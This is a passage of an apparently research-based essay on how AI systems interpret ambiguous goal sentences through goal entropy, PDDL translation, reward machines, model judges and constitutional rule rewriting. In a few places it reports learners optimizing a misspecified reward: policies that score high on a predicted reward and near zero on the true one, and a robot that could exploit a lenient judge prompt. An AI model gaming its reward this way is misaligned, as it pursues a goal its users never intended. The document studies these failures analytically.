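As the probability of the sentence rises from 0.50 to 0.95, a system that tracks only H(G) records a drop of 0.71 bits, but the total uncertainty about what the user wants falls by only 0.28 bits. Most of the apparent progress comes from replacing uncertainty about whether the user wants "tidied" or "copied" with uncertainty about whether they want "deleted" or "archived".

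This affects any system that uses entropy to decide when to ask a question. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues asks a question if its entropy over goals is high relative to the penalty for interrupting. The emotional support system proposes a new need if its entropy stays above a threshold. Neither calculation includes H(Z | G), so ambiguity within the most probable goal sentence can't trigger either response unless it also appears as a separate hypothesis.

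A large H(Z | G) isn't always a problem, though. If "noonish" could mean any of ten equally likely time limits, the uncertainty about the reading is about 3.3 bits, and doubling the number of limits adds another bit. But lunch at 12:02 may satisfy them all. Entropy counts differences between readings even when, unlike in the folder example, the readings don't conflict in the situation at hand.

### Paraphrases that divide probability

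Counting sentences can also exaggerate uncertainty, because several sentences may express the same goal. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests for language models. A model may split its probability between "computer", the right answer, and "PC", which isn't among the options, so that "computer" scores lower than a wrong answer. The proposed remedy is to adjust each option's score for how likely its wording is in that kind of task, regardless of the specific question.

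Suppose a user wants a folder either tidied (probability 0.6) or copied to a laptop (0.4). A system lists "tidied", "cleaned up" and "put in order" as separate goals, although they all mean the same thing. If it divides the 0.6 equally between them, each gets 0.2 and "copied" ranks first with 0.4. The entropy over sentences is 1.92 bits, but about half of that is uncertainty about wording. Asking whether the user wants the folder "tidied" or "put in order" would be pointless.

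A system can make the opposite mistake by giving every listed sentence the same starting probability, which makes a goal look more probable when it is listed in several wordings. Suppose the evidence favors tidying over copying by 3 to 2. With one sentence for each goal, tidying gets 0.6. With three paraphrases of tidying and one sentence for copying, each paraphrase gets about 0.27 and copying gets about 0.18, so tidying's total rises to about 0.82.

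*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which paraphrases can't change which listed answer is most probable. The total probability of all text outside the listed answers must be smaller than the gap between the top two answers. If the top two have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, and everything else has 0.20, then adding all of the 0.20 to the runner-up raises it only to 0.45.

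GOOD's pairwise version handles paraphrases better, because the ranking model can rate two equivalent lists as equally likely, and both can have high win rates. Its prompt for removing goals also targets lists that largely repeat others. More generally, a system can group sentences with the same meaning and add up their probabilities. This corrects H(G), but it can't separate two goals that share a single sentence, because grouping only merges hypotheses.

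### How evidence gets lost

When the user says "I may need last year's figures again", Bayes' rule gives the archiving reading a new probability of

P(A | g, u) = 0.4 × 0.30 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8

Archiving was less likely than deletion before the remark and is now four times as likely as deletion. How the probability of the goal sentence changes depends on how likely the remark is under the rival goal. If someone who wants the folder copied to a laptop would also make the remark with probability 0.15, the probability of the goal sentence stays at exactly 0.95.

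A system that stores only the probabilities of sentences therefore has the same record before and after the remark. When it acts, it has to ground "the user wants the project folder tidied" from scratch. The probability of archiving falls from 0.8 back to 0.4, so the system deletes the files because deletion is now the more likely reading. It has used P(z | g) where it needed P(z | g, u). The two are equal only if the remark is equally probable under every reading, as "this folder is a mess" was.

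The loss can affect later rankings too. Suppose the user makes a second remark of the same kind, whose probability under each reading doesn't depend on the first. Since archiving now has a probability of 0.8, the second remark's probability under the sentence should be 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25. A system that scores the second remark in isolation uses 0.15 again, which underestimates how well the sentence fits the user's remarks. GOOD's role-play version can avoid this error because the model has the transcript when it scores each reply.

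A good reply to the whole argument is that GOOD doesn't act on the sentence alone, since the planning prompt in both versions includes the dialogue. A planning model could act on the remark about last year's figures and archive the files, whatever the stored probabilities are. In the 2026 experiments with pairwise ranking, the planner was also generally a stronger model than the ranker. One configuration used GPT-5.4-nano without reasoning to rank the goals and GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort to plan.

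Filbry and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They asked language models to state their probabilities as evidence arrived, and found that the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Models with modern reasoning abilities did far better. They computed exact posteriors where an exact answer existed and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also closely approximated answers that had no exact formula. But ProteinWorld gave the models a fixed list of protein classes, whereas a planner with the sentence "tidied" must think of deletion and archiving as separate possibilities before it can weigh the remark correctly.

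The developers' explanation of GOOD's results also weakens the reply. GOOD did better than a planner that worked from the full conversation, and they think that planner probably became confused as the dialogue grew longer. If so, a planner may miss evidence about which reading the user means when that evidence appears only in a long dialogue. One could test whether the planner uses such evidence by removing the remark about last year's figures from the transcript and seeing whether the plan changes. Neither GOOD nor its evaluation includes this test, so when GOOD acts correctly, it is unclear whether the planner used the evidence or its default reading happened to match the user's.

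### What the experiments tested

One test of the role-play version covered only the scoring method. Ma and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with five answers each and had a model write four rephrasings of every answer, which gave 20 goals per question. They then scored the original wording of the correct answer under each goal. A result was correct if the top goal was any of that answer's four rephrasings, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Llama 3 8B scored 94.4% and Llama 3 70B scored 88.3%. Adding "Unspecified" to the list of goals lowered these figures slightly, to 93.2% and 86.4%. The method is evidently good at matching a sentence to its paraphrases. Because any paraphrase counted as correct, the test treated sentences with the same meaning as one goal, and it included no sentences with two meanings.

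They also tested the whole system on grocery shopping and a simulated household robot, with a language model simulating the user. It outperformed a version that picked the most likely goal by prompting a model. Human raters did not rate it significantly higher than a version that used the dialogue but tracked no goals, although this evidence is limited to 13 evaluations for groceries and 19 for the robot.

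The 2026 version was tested on groceries, household robotics and coding. GPT-4o-mini played the user in all three, following a written profile and an instruction not to reveal the user's preferences too quickly. One shopper, Zoe, is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake. The coding users mostly want short Python functions, such as one that finds all numbers in a range divisible by a given number. Another set of coding tasks involves fixing real software issues. Language models scored the results against the profiles.

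An earlier round of these experiments, on groceries and the robot only, included a small check by human raters. It compared a planner using the full conversation with two forms of GOOD, one with pairwise ranking and one that prompted a model to pick the likeliest goal. GPT-4.1-mini did the ranking and planning. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Groceries, human raters | Groceries, model judge | Robot, human raters | Robot, model judge |
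| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full conversation | 65 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
| GOOD, pairwise | 75 | 82 | 63 | 76 |
| GOOD, direct prompt | 77 | 84 | 62 | 48 |

Human raters and the model judge both rated GOOD above the full conversation, which is decent evidence that keeping an explicit list of goals helps. The evidence that calculating probabilities helps is weaker. On the robot tasks, the model judge scored pairwise ranking 28 points above direct prompting, but the human raters' scores for the two differed by less than 2 points. On groceries, both rated direct prompting higher. The reported correlations between human and model scores are high, at 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot tasks, but calculating them from the three averages in each domain gives the same figures, so each correlation seems to be based on only three data points.

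In a separate 30-question test of ranking, pairwise ranking picked the true option every time it was on the list, while direct prompting scored between 56% and 63%. With only 30 questions, the error rate of pairwise ranking could still be around 10%, but the gap is large. When the true option was missing, every method scored only about a third. Better ranking did not solve the problem that Bobu and colleagues found in their coffee-carrying robot, whose hypotheses never included the right one. Ghose and colleagues used GOOD as a baseline and reported that their own method made fewer mistakes by also using the person's actions.

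None of these experiments gives one goal sentence two conflicting readings and checks which one the system acts on. Some of the robot profiles nearly do this. One user wants "all your valuable things" moved into a safe, and "valuable" could mean expensive or sentimental. But there is only one such user, so a system whose default reading happened to match the scorer's would do well without having evaluated the other.

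Overall scores can also hide a serious misreading. One of the 2026 rubrics for Zoe's cart gives 40% of the marks for essential ingredients, 20% for useful ones, 10% for extras and 30% for avoiding forbidden items. A single forbidden item reduces the score for the last part from 10 to 3. Zoe has a nut allergy, but a cart that included almonds and earned full marks on the other three parts would still score 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10.

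The design of *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) would suit the missing test better. Its simulated user has a hidden intent that determines a target answer, and the system's reward at the final turn depends on that answer. In the folder example, two simulated users could both want the folder "tidied", one meaning that the old files should be deleted and the other that they should be archived. Both would start with the same dialogue, and each would later make one remark that shows which meaning they intended. The score would depend on whether the old files still existed at the end. A system could identify the goal sentence correctly for both users and still fail one of them.

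## Turning the sentence into a formal goal or reward code

After a system has settled on "the user wants the project folder tidied", it still has to work out which outcomes satisfy that sentence. One approach is to have a language model translate the sentence into a formal goal, written in a notation with exact rules, so that ordinary software can check any state against it. A planner then searches for actions that reach a satisfying state, or a learning algorithm learns by trial and error to reach one. The translation is the grounding step, after which the system uses the formal goal instead of the sentence.

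### From "tidied" to a condition that software can check

The standard notation for automated planning is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (properties and relations that are true or false in a given state) and the available actions. A problem file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal, which is a condition on the final state. For the folder, a language model might write:

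```
(:goal (forall (?f - file)
   (imply (> (age ?f) 365)
          (not (in ?f project)))))
```

The formal goal requires every file more than 365 days old to be outside the project folder. This condition is exact, but deleting the old files and archiving them both satisfy it. The planner therefore chooses between them, usually by finding the plan with the fewest actions or the lowest total action cost. If archiving requires the extra step of creating an archive, the planner deletes the files, although nobody decided that "tidied" meant deletion.

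The translator could choose a reading itself by replacing the last line with `(deleted ?f)` or `(in ?f archive)`, but it can only use predicates that the domain contains. If the designer never defined an archive, the translator can't write the archiving goal.

The other parts of the formula also narrow what the sentence can mean. The number 365 is one possible cutoff for "old", and `age` might count from a file's creation or from its last edit, so a five-year-old template edited yesterday could count as old or new. Under `forall`, every old file must go, though the user might be content to lose most of the clutter. If `in` covers only files directly inside the folder, old files in subfolders can stay.

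The formula also doesn't mention the recent files. A planner that minimizes its actions will usually leave them alone, since deleting them takes extra actions. But if the domain has a single action that empties a folder, that action satisfies the goal in fewer steps than deleting ten old files one by one. The designer can add a condition that every recent file stays in place, but Recanati's argument about unstated assumptions suggests that she won't be able to add one for everything the user takes for granted.

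Other notations can express more, so the translator has more to decide. Linear temporal logic describes a whole sequence of states, with operators such as "eventually" and "always". A translator using it has to choose whether the folder should be tidy at some point or stay tidy from then on, and whether colleagues must be able to open the shared files throughout the move or only at the end. A reward program returns a number. It might give one point for each old file removed and subtract five for each recent file lost. A learner that maximizes this reward will prefer removing six old files and losing one recent file to leaving every file in place, even though the user's sentence didn't say how to weigh old files against recent ones.

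### Wrong translations and chosen readings

A translation may be invalid, for example because it has a missing bracket or uses a predicate `tidy` that the domain lacks. The planner rejects it, so the failure is easy to notice. A translation may also be valid but express a goal nobody meant, such as one that an empty folder would satisfy. Software won't detect this, but a reviewer who understands the sentence can. Finally, the translator may write `(deleted ?f)` when the user wanted the files archived. The same reviewer could well approve this, because deletion is a legitimate reading of "tidied". The mistake will be noticed only if someone asks the user or thinks of the other reading.

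*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models from 2025 on 90 goals, mostly for testing video games. The researchers' colleagues wrote the goals, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. The domains could express 45 of the goals, and for the other 45 the correct response was to say that they couldn't be expressed.

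The list of inexpressible goals shows that a planning domain can leave out much of what people ordinarily want. The shooting game had no predicate for "hide under a staircase". "Eliminate two bots within a 10 seconds time interval" requires keeping track of time. Another tester wanted to check that a rifleman takes longer than a rocket launcher to destroy a tank. That requires comparing two separate fights, but a PDDL goal describes one final state.

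All six models answered between 92% and 96% of the items correctly. The reported rates imply 33 errors in 540 answers. The most common error, with 18 cases, was writing a formal goal for a sentence that the domain couldn't express. An equivalent error with files would be writing a deletion goal for a request to archive them, because the domain can only delete. In nine other cases, a model refused to write a goal that the domain could express. Only one answer had invalid syntax. That leaves about five valid goals with the wrong meaning.

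These figures do not measure how often a model chose one legitimate reading among several. The prompt allowed the models to reject goals that were too ambiguous, but the list marks only one goal as deliberately ambiguous, "build an army of 5 tanks", in a game with both pulse tanks and hover tanks. Some of the goals that counted as expressible also have more than one reading. "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" could mean having 40,000 at one time or collecting 40,000 in total, including any already spent. The prompt's example of a resource goal fits the first reading, since it sets a minimum for what is presumably the current stock. A PDDL expert judged the answers that didn't exactly match a reference goal, so the accuracy figures partly reflect which readings the expert accepted.

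Balyo and colleagues also made two changes to the prompt that improved accuracy but may make misreadings more likely. They removed the initial state because the models made more mistakes with long problem files. Yet the initial state can indicate what someone means. For example, if the user already has an archive with a folder for each previous year, "tidied" probably doesn't mean deletion. They also told the models to avoid quantifiers and use as few predicates as necessary, because elaborate goals were often wrong. A model following these instructions may leave out conditions about what must stay unchanged.

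In other systems, the designers tell the translator to choose one interpretation. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested two small, 7-billion-parameter models on 338 instructions for a simulated household robot. The models had to convert each instruction into object states, relations between objects and required actions. The prompt included the line "If multiple interpretations are possible, choose the most likely one."

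Their method samples five translations, discards the invalid ones, groups equivalent ones and keeps the largest group. It raised one model's F1 score from 21% to 34% and the other's from 24% to 26%. F1 combines the share of proposed conditions that are correct with the share of correct conditions that the model finds. Results from models this small are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the voting procedure would affect ambiguous sentences the same way with any model.

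Suppose a model reads "tidied" as deletion with probability 0.6 and as archiving with probability 0.4, independently each time. A majority vote over five samples gives deletion 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples gives it about 98% of the time. Voting makes the output more consistent without adding any information about the user. A three-to-two split among the samples is a sign that the sentence might have two readings, and the vote discards it. Xu and colleagues treat such minority answers as errors to filter out. For models with scores this low, most of these answers probably are errors, but the scoring compares each answer with a single reference set of conditions, so it would penalize a second legitimate reading as if it were a mistake.

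Their prompt also includes sample goals for washing clothes that are valid but probably don't capture the intended result. They require the machine to be on, the clothes to be inside it and a "wash" action to take place. They don't require the clothes to end up clean, although "clean" is a permitted state.

### Using language as evidence about formal goals

A system can start with formal goals and use the person's words to decide between them, which avoids translating the words. CLIPS, the system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), does this. Each of its hypotheses is a set of final states, like S_g in the open-universe game, except that the set's members are fully defined.

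For each goal, CLIPS works out a plan π for the person and the assistant together. It assumes that the person roughly follows this plan and sometimes mentions a few of its important steps, which form a command c. A language model then estimates how likely the person's words u would be as a way of expressing that command. The probability of the words under the plan is

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | π)

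where the sum runs over the possible commands. Unlike the role-play version of GOOD, which leaves its average over readings inside one language model's score, CLIPS calculates each term separately and keeps a separate probability for each goal and plan. It also updates these probabilities when the person acts. If the user with the untidy folder creates an empty folder called "archive", this makes sense as part of a plan to archive the old files and none as part of a plan to delete them. The probability of archiving rises, and it is still higher when the system chooses what to do.

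The tests of CLIPS used 30 problems in a grid puzzle, where a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and 25 problems in a household simulator. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when there are three. CLIPS infers from her movements that she wants the yellow gem and fetches the key she needs. In the household simulator, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each.

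One baseline translated the instruction into a command and carried it out in the most efficient way, much as a planner would with a formal goal. In the grid puzzle, 65% of the help it chose was correct, and it provided 54% of the help that was needed. CLIPS scored 97% on both measures, while human raters scored 83% and 85%. In the household simulator, CLIPS scored 87% and 100%, while the equivalent baseline scored 64% and 70%.

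These results are good evidence against translating an instruction in isolation, but weaker evidence against translation in general, because the baseline never saw what the person was doing. A translator with that information might have done much better. GPT-4V, which saw an image of the puzzle, did worse than the baseline, but it dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current models.

CLIPS has no residual ambiguity about which states satisfy a hypothesized goal, but someone has to list the possible goals. It evaluates every listed goal and possible command, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge becomes impractical as their numbers grow. CLIPS also can't ask questions.

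The word-guessing model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested with lettered blocks doesn't have to consider a complete list. It uses sequential Monte Carlo, a method that represents a probability distribution with a small, changing set of weighted guesses. After each move, the model proposes N new words that the player might be spelling. It gives each proposed goal g the weight

weight = P(g, plans, observations) / Q(g)

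The numerator is the joint probability of the goal, the plans for reaching it and the observations so far, and Q(g) is the probability of proposing g. The model then randomly selects N guesses to keep, favoring those with high weights, and repeats the process after the next move.

Dividing by Q(g) prevents a goal from seeming more probable just because the model proposes it often. Suppose a similar model for the folder proposes deletion 80% of the time and archiving 20%, although their prior probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Before any evidence arrives, each deletion proposal has a weight of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and each archiving proposal 0.4/0.2, or 2. Multiplying these weights by how often each goal is proposed gives average totals of 0.6 and 0.4, which match the priors. A list of goal sentences that contains three paraphrases of one goal lacks this correction.

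The correction can't help a goal that the model doesn't propose. If each proposal has an 80% chance of being deletion, five proposals would all be deletion about a third of the time, and two would both be deletion 64% of the time, though each new observation gives the model another chance to propose a different goal. The version of the word model that best matched people's guesses used only two proposals. This suggests that people also consider few goals at once. If so, someone reviewing a translation could easily overlook the same reading as the translator.

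The word model can represent only exact arrangements of blocks, so it can't represent a goal such as "spell something funny". It also learns only from actions, not from anything the player says.

### Asking people how to score their goals

Another option is to ask the person to state both the goal and the rule for scoring it. Davidson, Todd and colleagues, in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 goals in this way. Participants played a game in which they launched a ball at bins, boxes and other objects. They invented goals, described each one in words and assigned points to particular results. They made at least six attempts at each goal and scored each attempt. A language model drafted a reward program for each goal. The researchers checked and corrected the program, using the participant's scores to test whether it captured the goal.

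The published examples show how much a description can leave out. One participant wrote, "Elevate the ball over the conveyor and into the bin." The scoring rule gave 10 points for landing in the top bin, gave 5 for passing over the conveyors without hitting the portal, and subtracted 5 for hitting the portal. The description doesn't mention a portal or specify which bin. Another participant wanted the ball inside a basket, with "bonus points for breaking the boxes." The rule gave 10 points for the basket and 2 for a box. The description doesn't specify those values or whether a broken box counts when the ball misses the basket.

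But the scoring rules can also omit things that the descriptions include. One person wanted the ball to bounce off at least one object or portal before reaching a crate, but awarded 10 points just for "Ball in crate". A program based only on that rule would award the 10 points even if the ball flew straight in. A system therefore can't treat the scoring rules as the complete goal and ignore the description. The attempts that participants scored themselves help here because they show how a person judges actual outcomes.

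Once the program is right, a computer can run it on every possible shot. Each shot has one of 100 power settings and one of 360 angles, so Davidson and colleagues could score all 36,000 shots for every goal. They used these scores to infer which goal a participant was attempting, and did better than chance with two to eight candidate goals. Someone with two programs for the same sentence could compare the programs' scores to find every shot where they differ.

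This precision limited what participants could ask for. The researchers required goals to be objectively measurable and reasonably achievable, and they note that people's everyday goals often have subjective or fuzzy criteria. A participant could ask for a shot that hit two bouncers but not for one that looked elegant. A goal that used the word "tidied" might well have failed the requirement to be objectively measurable.

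### Connecting the symbols to the world

The rules of PDDL give `(deleted ?f)` a single formal meaning, but they don't determine which states of an actual computer make it true. They settle how symbols relate to each other, guaranteeing, for example, that a state satisfying "deleted and not shared" also satisfies "deleted". The designer still has to decide whether a file is deleted when it is in the trash or only after the trash has been emptied. A file in the trash still exists outside the project folder, so if `archived` means only that the file exists somewhere else, a file in the trash counts as archived.

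Designers usually hand-write the labeling function, the code that decides which symbols are true in a state. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, instead trained a neural network as the labeling function. They used trajectories, which are records of the states an agent passes through, with labels showing which basic statements were true at each step. In a simulation of a robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, the statements included "this drawer is open" and "the robot is lifting this box."

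They combined these statements using reward machines, which are small state diagrams. Each arrow has a condition for following it and a reward. A reward machine for the folder could start in a state where the old files need copying, move to a second state once they are all in the archive, and give a reward only when the originals are then removed. A robot can practice any such task without further instruction, because the learned labeling function determines which conditions hold and the machine supplies the reward.

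This worked well for new combinations of familiar statements. No training trajectory involved more than one box, but the robot learned to pick up all three in a specified order. A rival method learned to predict the reward for each complete task without separate statements. In the robot simulation, policies trained with that method scored high on the predicted reward but almost zero on the true one. They had optimized a goal nobody intended, which is a good reason to learn the meanings of small statements before combining them.

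However, the researchers wrote the function that labeled the training data by hand, and they used the same function to judge success. Their results show that the robot could learn one fixed interpretation of words like "open" and "lifted", not that other people would interpret the words in the same way. For example, the function already determined whether a drawer that is open by a centimeter counts as open or closed. The researchers acknowledge that the basic statements in their formal language can be ambiguous, although the language is unambiguous once those statements have meanings.

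More trajectories of the same kind may not resolve this. Suppose one labeling function counts a box as lifted when it is above the table, and another only when the gripper is holding it. The two could agree on every recording in which the robot handles a single box. If the robot picks up the red box with the blue one on top, the first function counts both boxes as lifted and the second counts only the red one. A robot rewarded for lifting both boxes could stop there under the first function, but would still have to grip the blue box under the second.

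## Letting a model judge whether the sentence is satisfied

A system can also leave "the user wants the project folder tidied" in ordinary language and have a language or vision-language model check the result. The model receives the sentence and an outcome, such as a list of files or a video of a robot, and returns a score. The system can use this score as a test of success or as a reward for training another model. The designer doesn't have to define "old" or "archive" in advance, and the model can score goals that a planning domain can't express, such as "make the slides look less gloomy."

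Let J(s, g) be the score, from 0 to 1, that the judge gives to state s for the goal sentence g. In the open-universe game, the reward depended on S_g, the set of states that satisfy g. A learner rewarded by a judge maximizes J(s, g) instead, so what it pursues depends on how the judge applies the words in g. If the judge gives 1 to a state where the old files are deleted and 0.8 to one where they are archived, the learner will delete them, regardless of what the user meant.

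Developers already use models as judges when training language models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes training with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria in ordinary language. A judge reads the whole rubric and a response, then returns a single number that serves as the reward. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares two responses using a principle drawn at random from a written list, and its preferences help train the final model. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that what the final model learns depends on how the judging model interpreted the principle. Under "minimize harm", for example, the judging model might count only physical harm or also harm to someone's reputation, and it might switch between the two unpredictably.

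A judge could in principle take several readings into account by giving each outcome the total probability of the readings it satisfies:

J(s, g) = Σ P(z | g) · r_z(s, g)

In "the user wants a light blanket", "light" could refer to weight or color. If the judge treated both readings as equally probable, it would score the thin white blanket 1 and the thin navy one 0.5, and a learner would then avoid the navy blanket. But if weight is the judge's default reading, both blankets score 1.

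The judge's input also limits which readings it can apply. A judge that receives only the contents of the project folder has to score deleting the old files and archiving them elsewhere equally, because the folder looks the same either way. If its input covers the whole disk, it can distinguish the two outcomes, and its scores will depend on how it interprets "tidied".

### Deciding whether a robot succeeded

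Robotics researchers use judging models because many recordings of robots don't indicate whether the robot completed its task. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model on about 52,600 recorded attempts. The model takes an instruction, ten frames of video and, where available, the final frames from other cameras, and returns a probability of success. On 268 new attempts by a familiar type of robot, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%.

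The judge did less well on 459 attempts from labs and robots that were new to it. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the model Chen started from, before the extra training. The training may have taught the judge what one set of labelers counted as success, although unfamiliar cameras and robots could explain the result just as well. Chen also reports 93.3% accuracy on 135 recordings from the wider robotics community, but these were clearly labeled, and different readings of an instruction would matter most in borderline cases.

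A judge can return the wrong score because it misperceives the outcome or because it applies the words differently from the person who wrote them. *OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. GPT-5 rejected 90% of the failures but recognized only 66% of the successes. It was instructed to report success only if the robot had fully completed the task as described. Some of the missed successes may therefore reflect a strict reading of the instruction, and others a failure to see what happened, but the two percentages don't show how many had each cause.

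*RoboReward* (2026) gives two examples of errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, on the instruction "Pull the drawer out." In one video, the robot misses the handle and the drawer stays closed, but the model scores the robot's progress as 5 out of 5, which is wrong on any reading of the instruction. In another, the robot opens the drawer and gets 2 out of 5. The researchers count this as a mistake too, and it probably is. But "pull the drawer out" can also mean removing the drawer from the cabinet, and on that reading 2 out of 5 is a sensible score.

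This example also shows that an intermediate score has no fixed meaning, although a learner responds to it the same way whatever it means. A score of 0.4 could mean that the robot has done 40% of the job, that the video suggests a 40% chance of success, or that the outcome satisfies a reading whose probability is 0.4.

Sometimes the designer decides in the judge's prompt how an instruction should be read. *WorldGym* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge low-resolution videos, where objects can be hard to tell apart, and GPT-4o was instructed to disregard the identities of objects when necessary. If the task was to pick up a particular object and put it in a basket, picking up any object would count. This is reasonable for blurry video, but a robot trained on this reward could score well by always grabbing the nearest object, and a user who asked it for a can of soup would not have seen the prompt that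 allowed this.

Good judging models can come close to human agreement on concrete instructions. *R³* (2026), which trains robots to reason in natural language, compared three judging models with the majority vote of three people on 100 items. The models agreed with the majority on 90, 91 and 93 items. Individual people agreed with it on about 95, but that figure is raised by their own votes counting toward the majority. One model's mismatches were all between the two lowest grades, and the researchers attribute them to scenes that the human raters also found ambiguous. The remaining disagreement seems to have little to do with the choice of judge. But people largely agree about what a red pentagon is, and they agree much less about what makes a folder tidy or a reply respectful.

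### How often judges disagree about a rule

He and colleagues measured disagreement on more abstract language. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude, and had five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families decide whether responses complied with them. The responses came from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

Their measure applies entropy to the verdicts. They define an interpreter as reasonable if its strategy relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification, and leads to reasoning without contradictions. In a scenario s, let P(y | s) be the share of reasonable interpreters who reach verdict y. The disagreement is

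D(s) = −Σ P(y | s) · log₂ P(y | s)

With five judges and yes-or-no verdicts, D is 0 if they all agree, about 0.72 if one dissents, and about 0.97 if they split three to two. Unlike the entropy of the readings, D ignores differences in interpretation that don't affect the verdicts in the scenario. If lunch arrives at 12:02 and every judge accepts that as "noonish", D is 0.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios. On two of those rules, the share was over 85%. One requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

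Some of this disagreement comes from noise rather than different readings. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), language-model judges were inconsistent when they rated the same text again. If each of five judges randomly departed from a common verdict 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of all scenarios. For at least one to dissent in 85% of scenarios, each would have to depart randomly about 32% of the time, so noise alone is a less plausible explanation for the two worst rules.

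The rephrasing of the rules probably contributed as well. Anthropic's rules guide a choice between two responses, as in "choose the response that most supports and encourages freedom." He et al. turned them into requirements on a single response, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom." If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, two correct answers might support freedom equally, and the original rule would give no reason to prefer either. Under the new version, the judge has to decide whether a spreadsheet formula supports freedom. One judge could reasonably say that it doesn't, and another that the rule doesn't apply, so the response complies. They would still be disagreeing about what the rule means, but the disagreement may come more from the rule's irrelevance to the request than from ambiguity in the word "freedom."

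He and colleagues also tested which readings the judges used by default. They asked each judge for a verdict three times: with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule broadly according to its purpose, and with an instruction to read its text narrowly. For scenarios where the broad and narrow instructions produced opposite verdicts, they checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five judges leaned toward broad readings on average, but the tendency depended on the rule. Broad readings completely dominated for "minimize existential risks for humanity", while most of the judges leaned toward narrow readings of a rule against toxicity, racism, sexism and other harms. So even if a judge usually reads broadly, a developer can't assume that it reads any particular rule that way.

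### Instructing the judges and rewriting the rule

Courts also have to apply ambiguous text and have conventions for doing so. He and colleagues turned these into twelve interpretive instructions, which were the broad and narrow ones and ten based on more specific legal conventions. They tested each instruction on the five rules that had produced the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For all five rules, average disagreement among the judges was at or near its highest when they received no instruction.

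Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about desiring humanity's benefit. He and colleagues accept that models may not follow instructions correctly, but argue that limiting the permitted interpretive strategies can't increase entropy. This isn't true in general. If nine of twelve interpreters say a response complies and three say it doesn't, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If a restriction keeps the three dissenters and only three of the others, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Requiring a single strategy does remove the disagreement if that strategy gives every judge the same verdict.

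Their other approach was to rewrite the rule. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, served as all twelve interpreters by following each instruction in turn. For five other rules, He and colleagues collected scenarios with an entropy of at least 0.9. With yes-or-no verdicts, this means at least four of the twelve interpreters disagreed with the rest. A smaller model was given a few of these scenarios and proposed ten new versions of the rule. The procedure kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated these steps for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement fell below 0.01.

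They also trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

(1 − β) · (1 − average D) + β · (1 − edit distance)

The edit distance measures how many characters differ between the old and new rules, and β sets the weight given to this difference. This is meant to stop the model from reaching agreement by writing a completely different rule. However, edit distance is a crude measure of changes in meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a rule's meaning while changing only a few characters.

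Here are the best revisions, with average entropies for 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewriting:

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
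| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements in consistency, but three of the revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. A recipe for lemon cake, for example, neither opposes nor promotes torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it "discourages and opposes" torture, but they can hardly disagree about whether it condones torture. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from making the rules easier to satisfy. A rule as easy to satisfy as "your response must contain at least one word" would have an entropy of 0.

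He and colleagues were aware of this risk. Seven people compared the original rules with the revisions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the five revisions in the table. Even so, He and colleagues discuss the difference between opposing torture and merely not condoning it as an example of how rewriting can change a rule.

He and colleagues' theoretical objective is to minimize disagreement in the worst case, but their procedure minimizes the average. Interpreters can still disagree about a rare, high-stakes request when average disagreement is very low. Because one model played every interpreter, low entropy shows that its verdicts no longer depend much on the instruction it receives, but other models might still apply the revised rule differently. He and colleagues also note that they chose the twelve instructions ad hoc, and that four of them often account for most of the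 variation.

### Agreement with whom?

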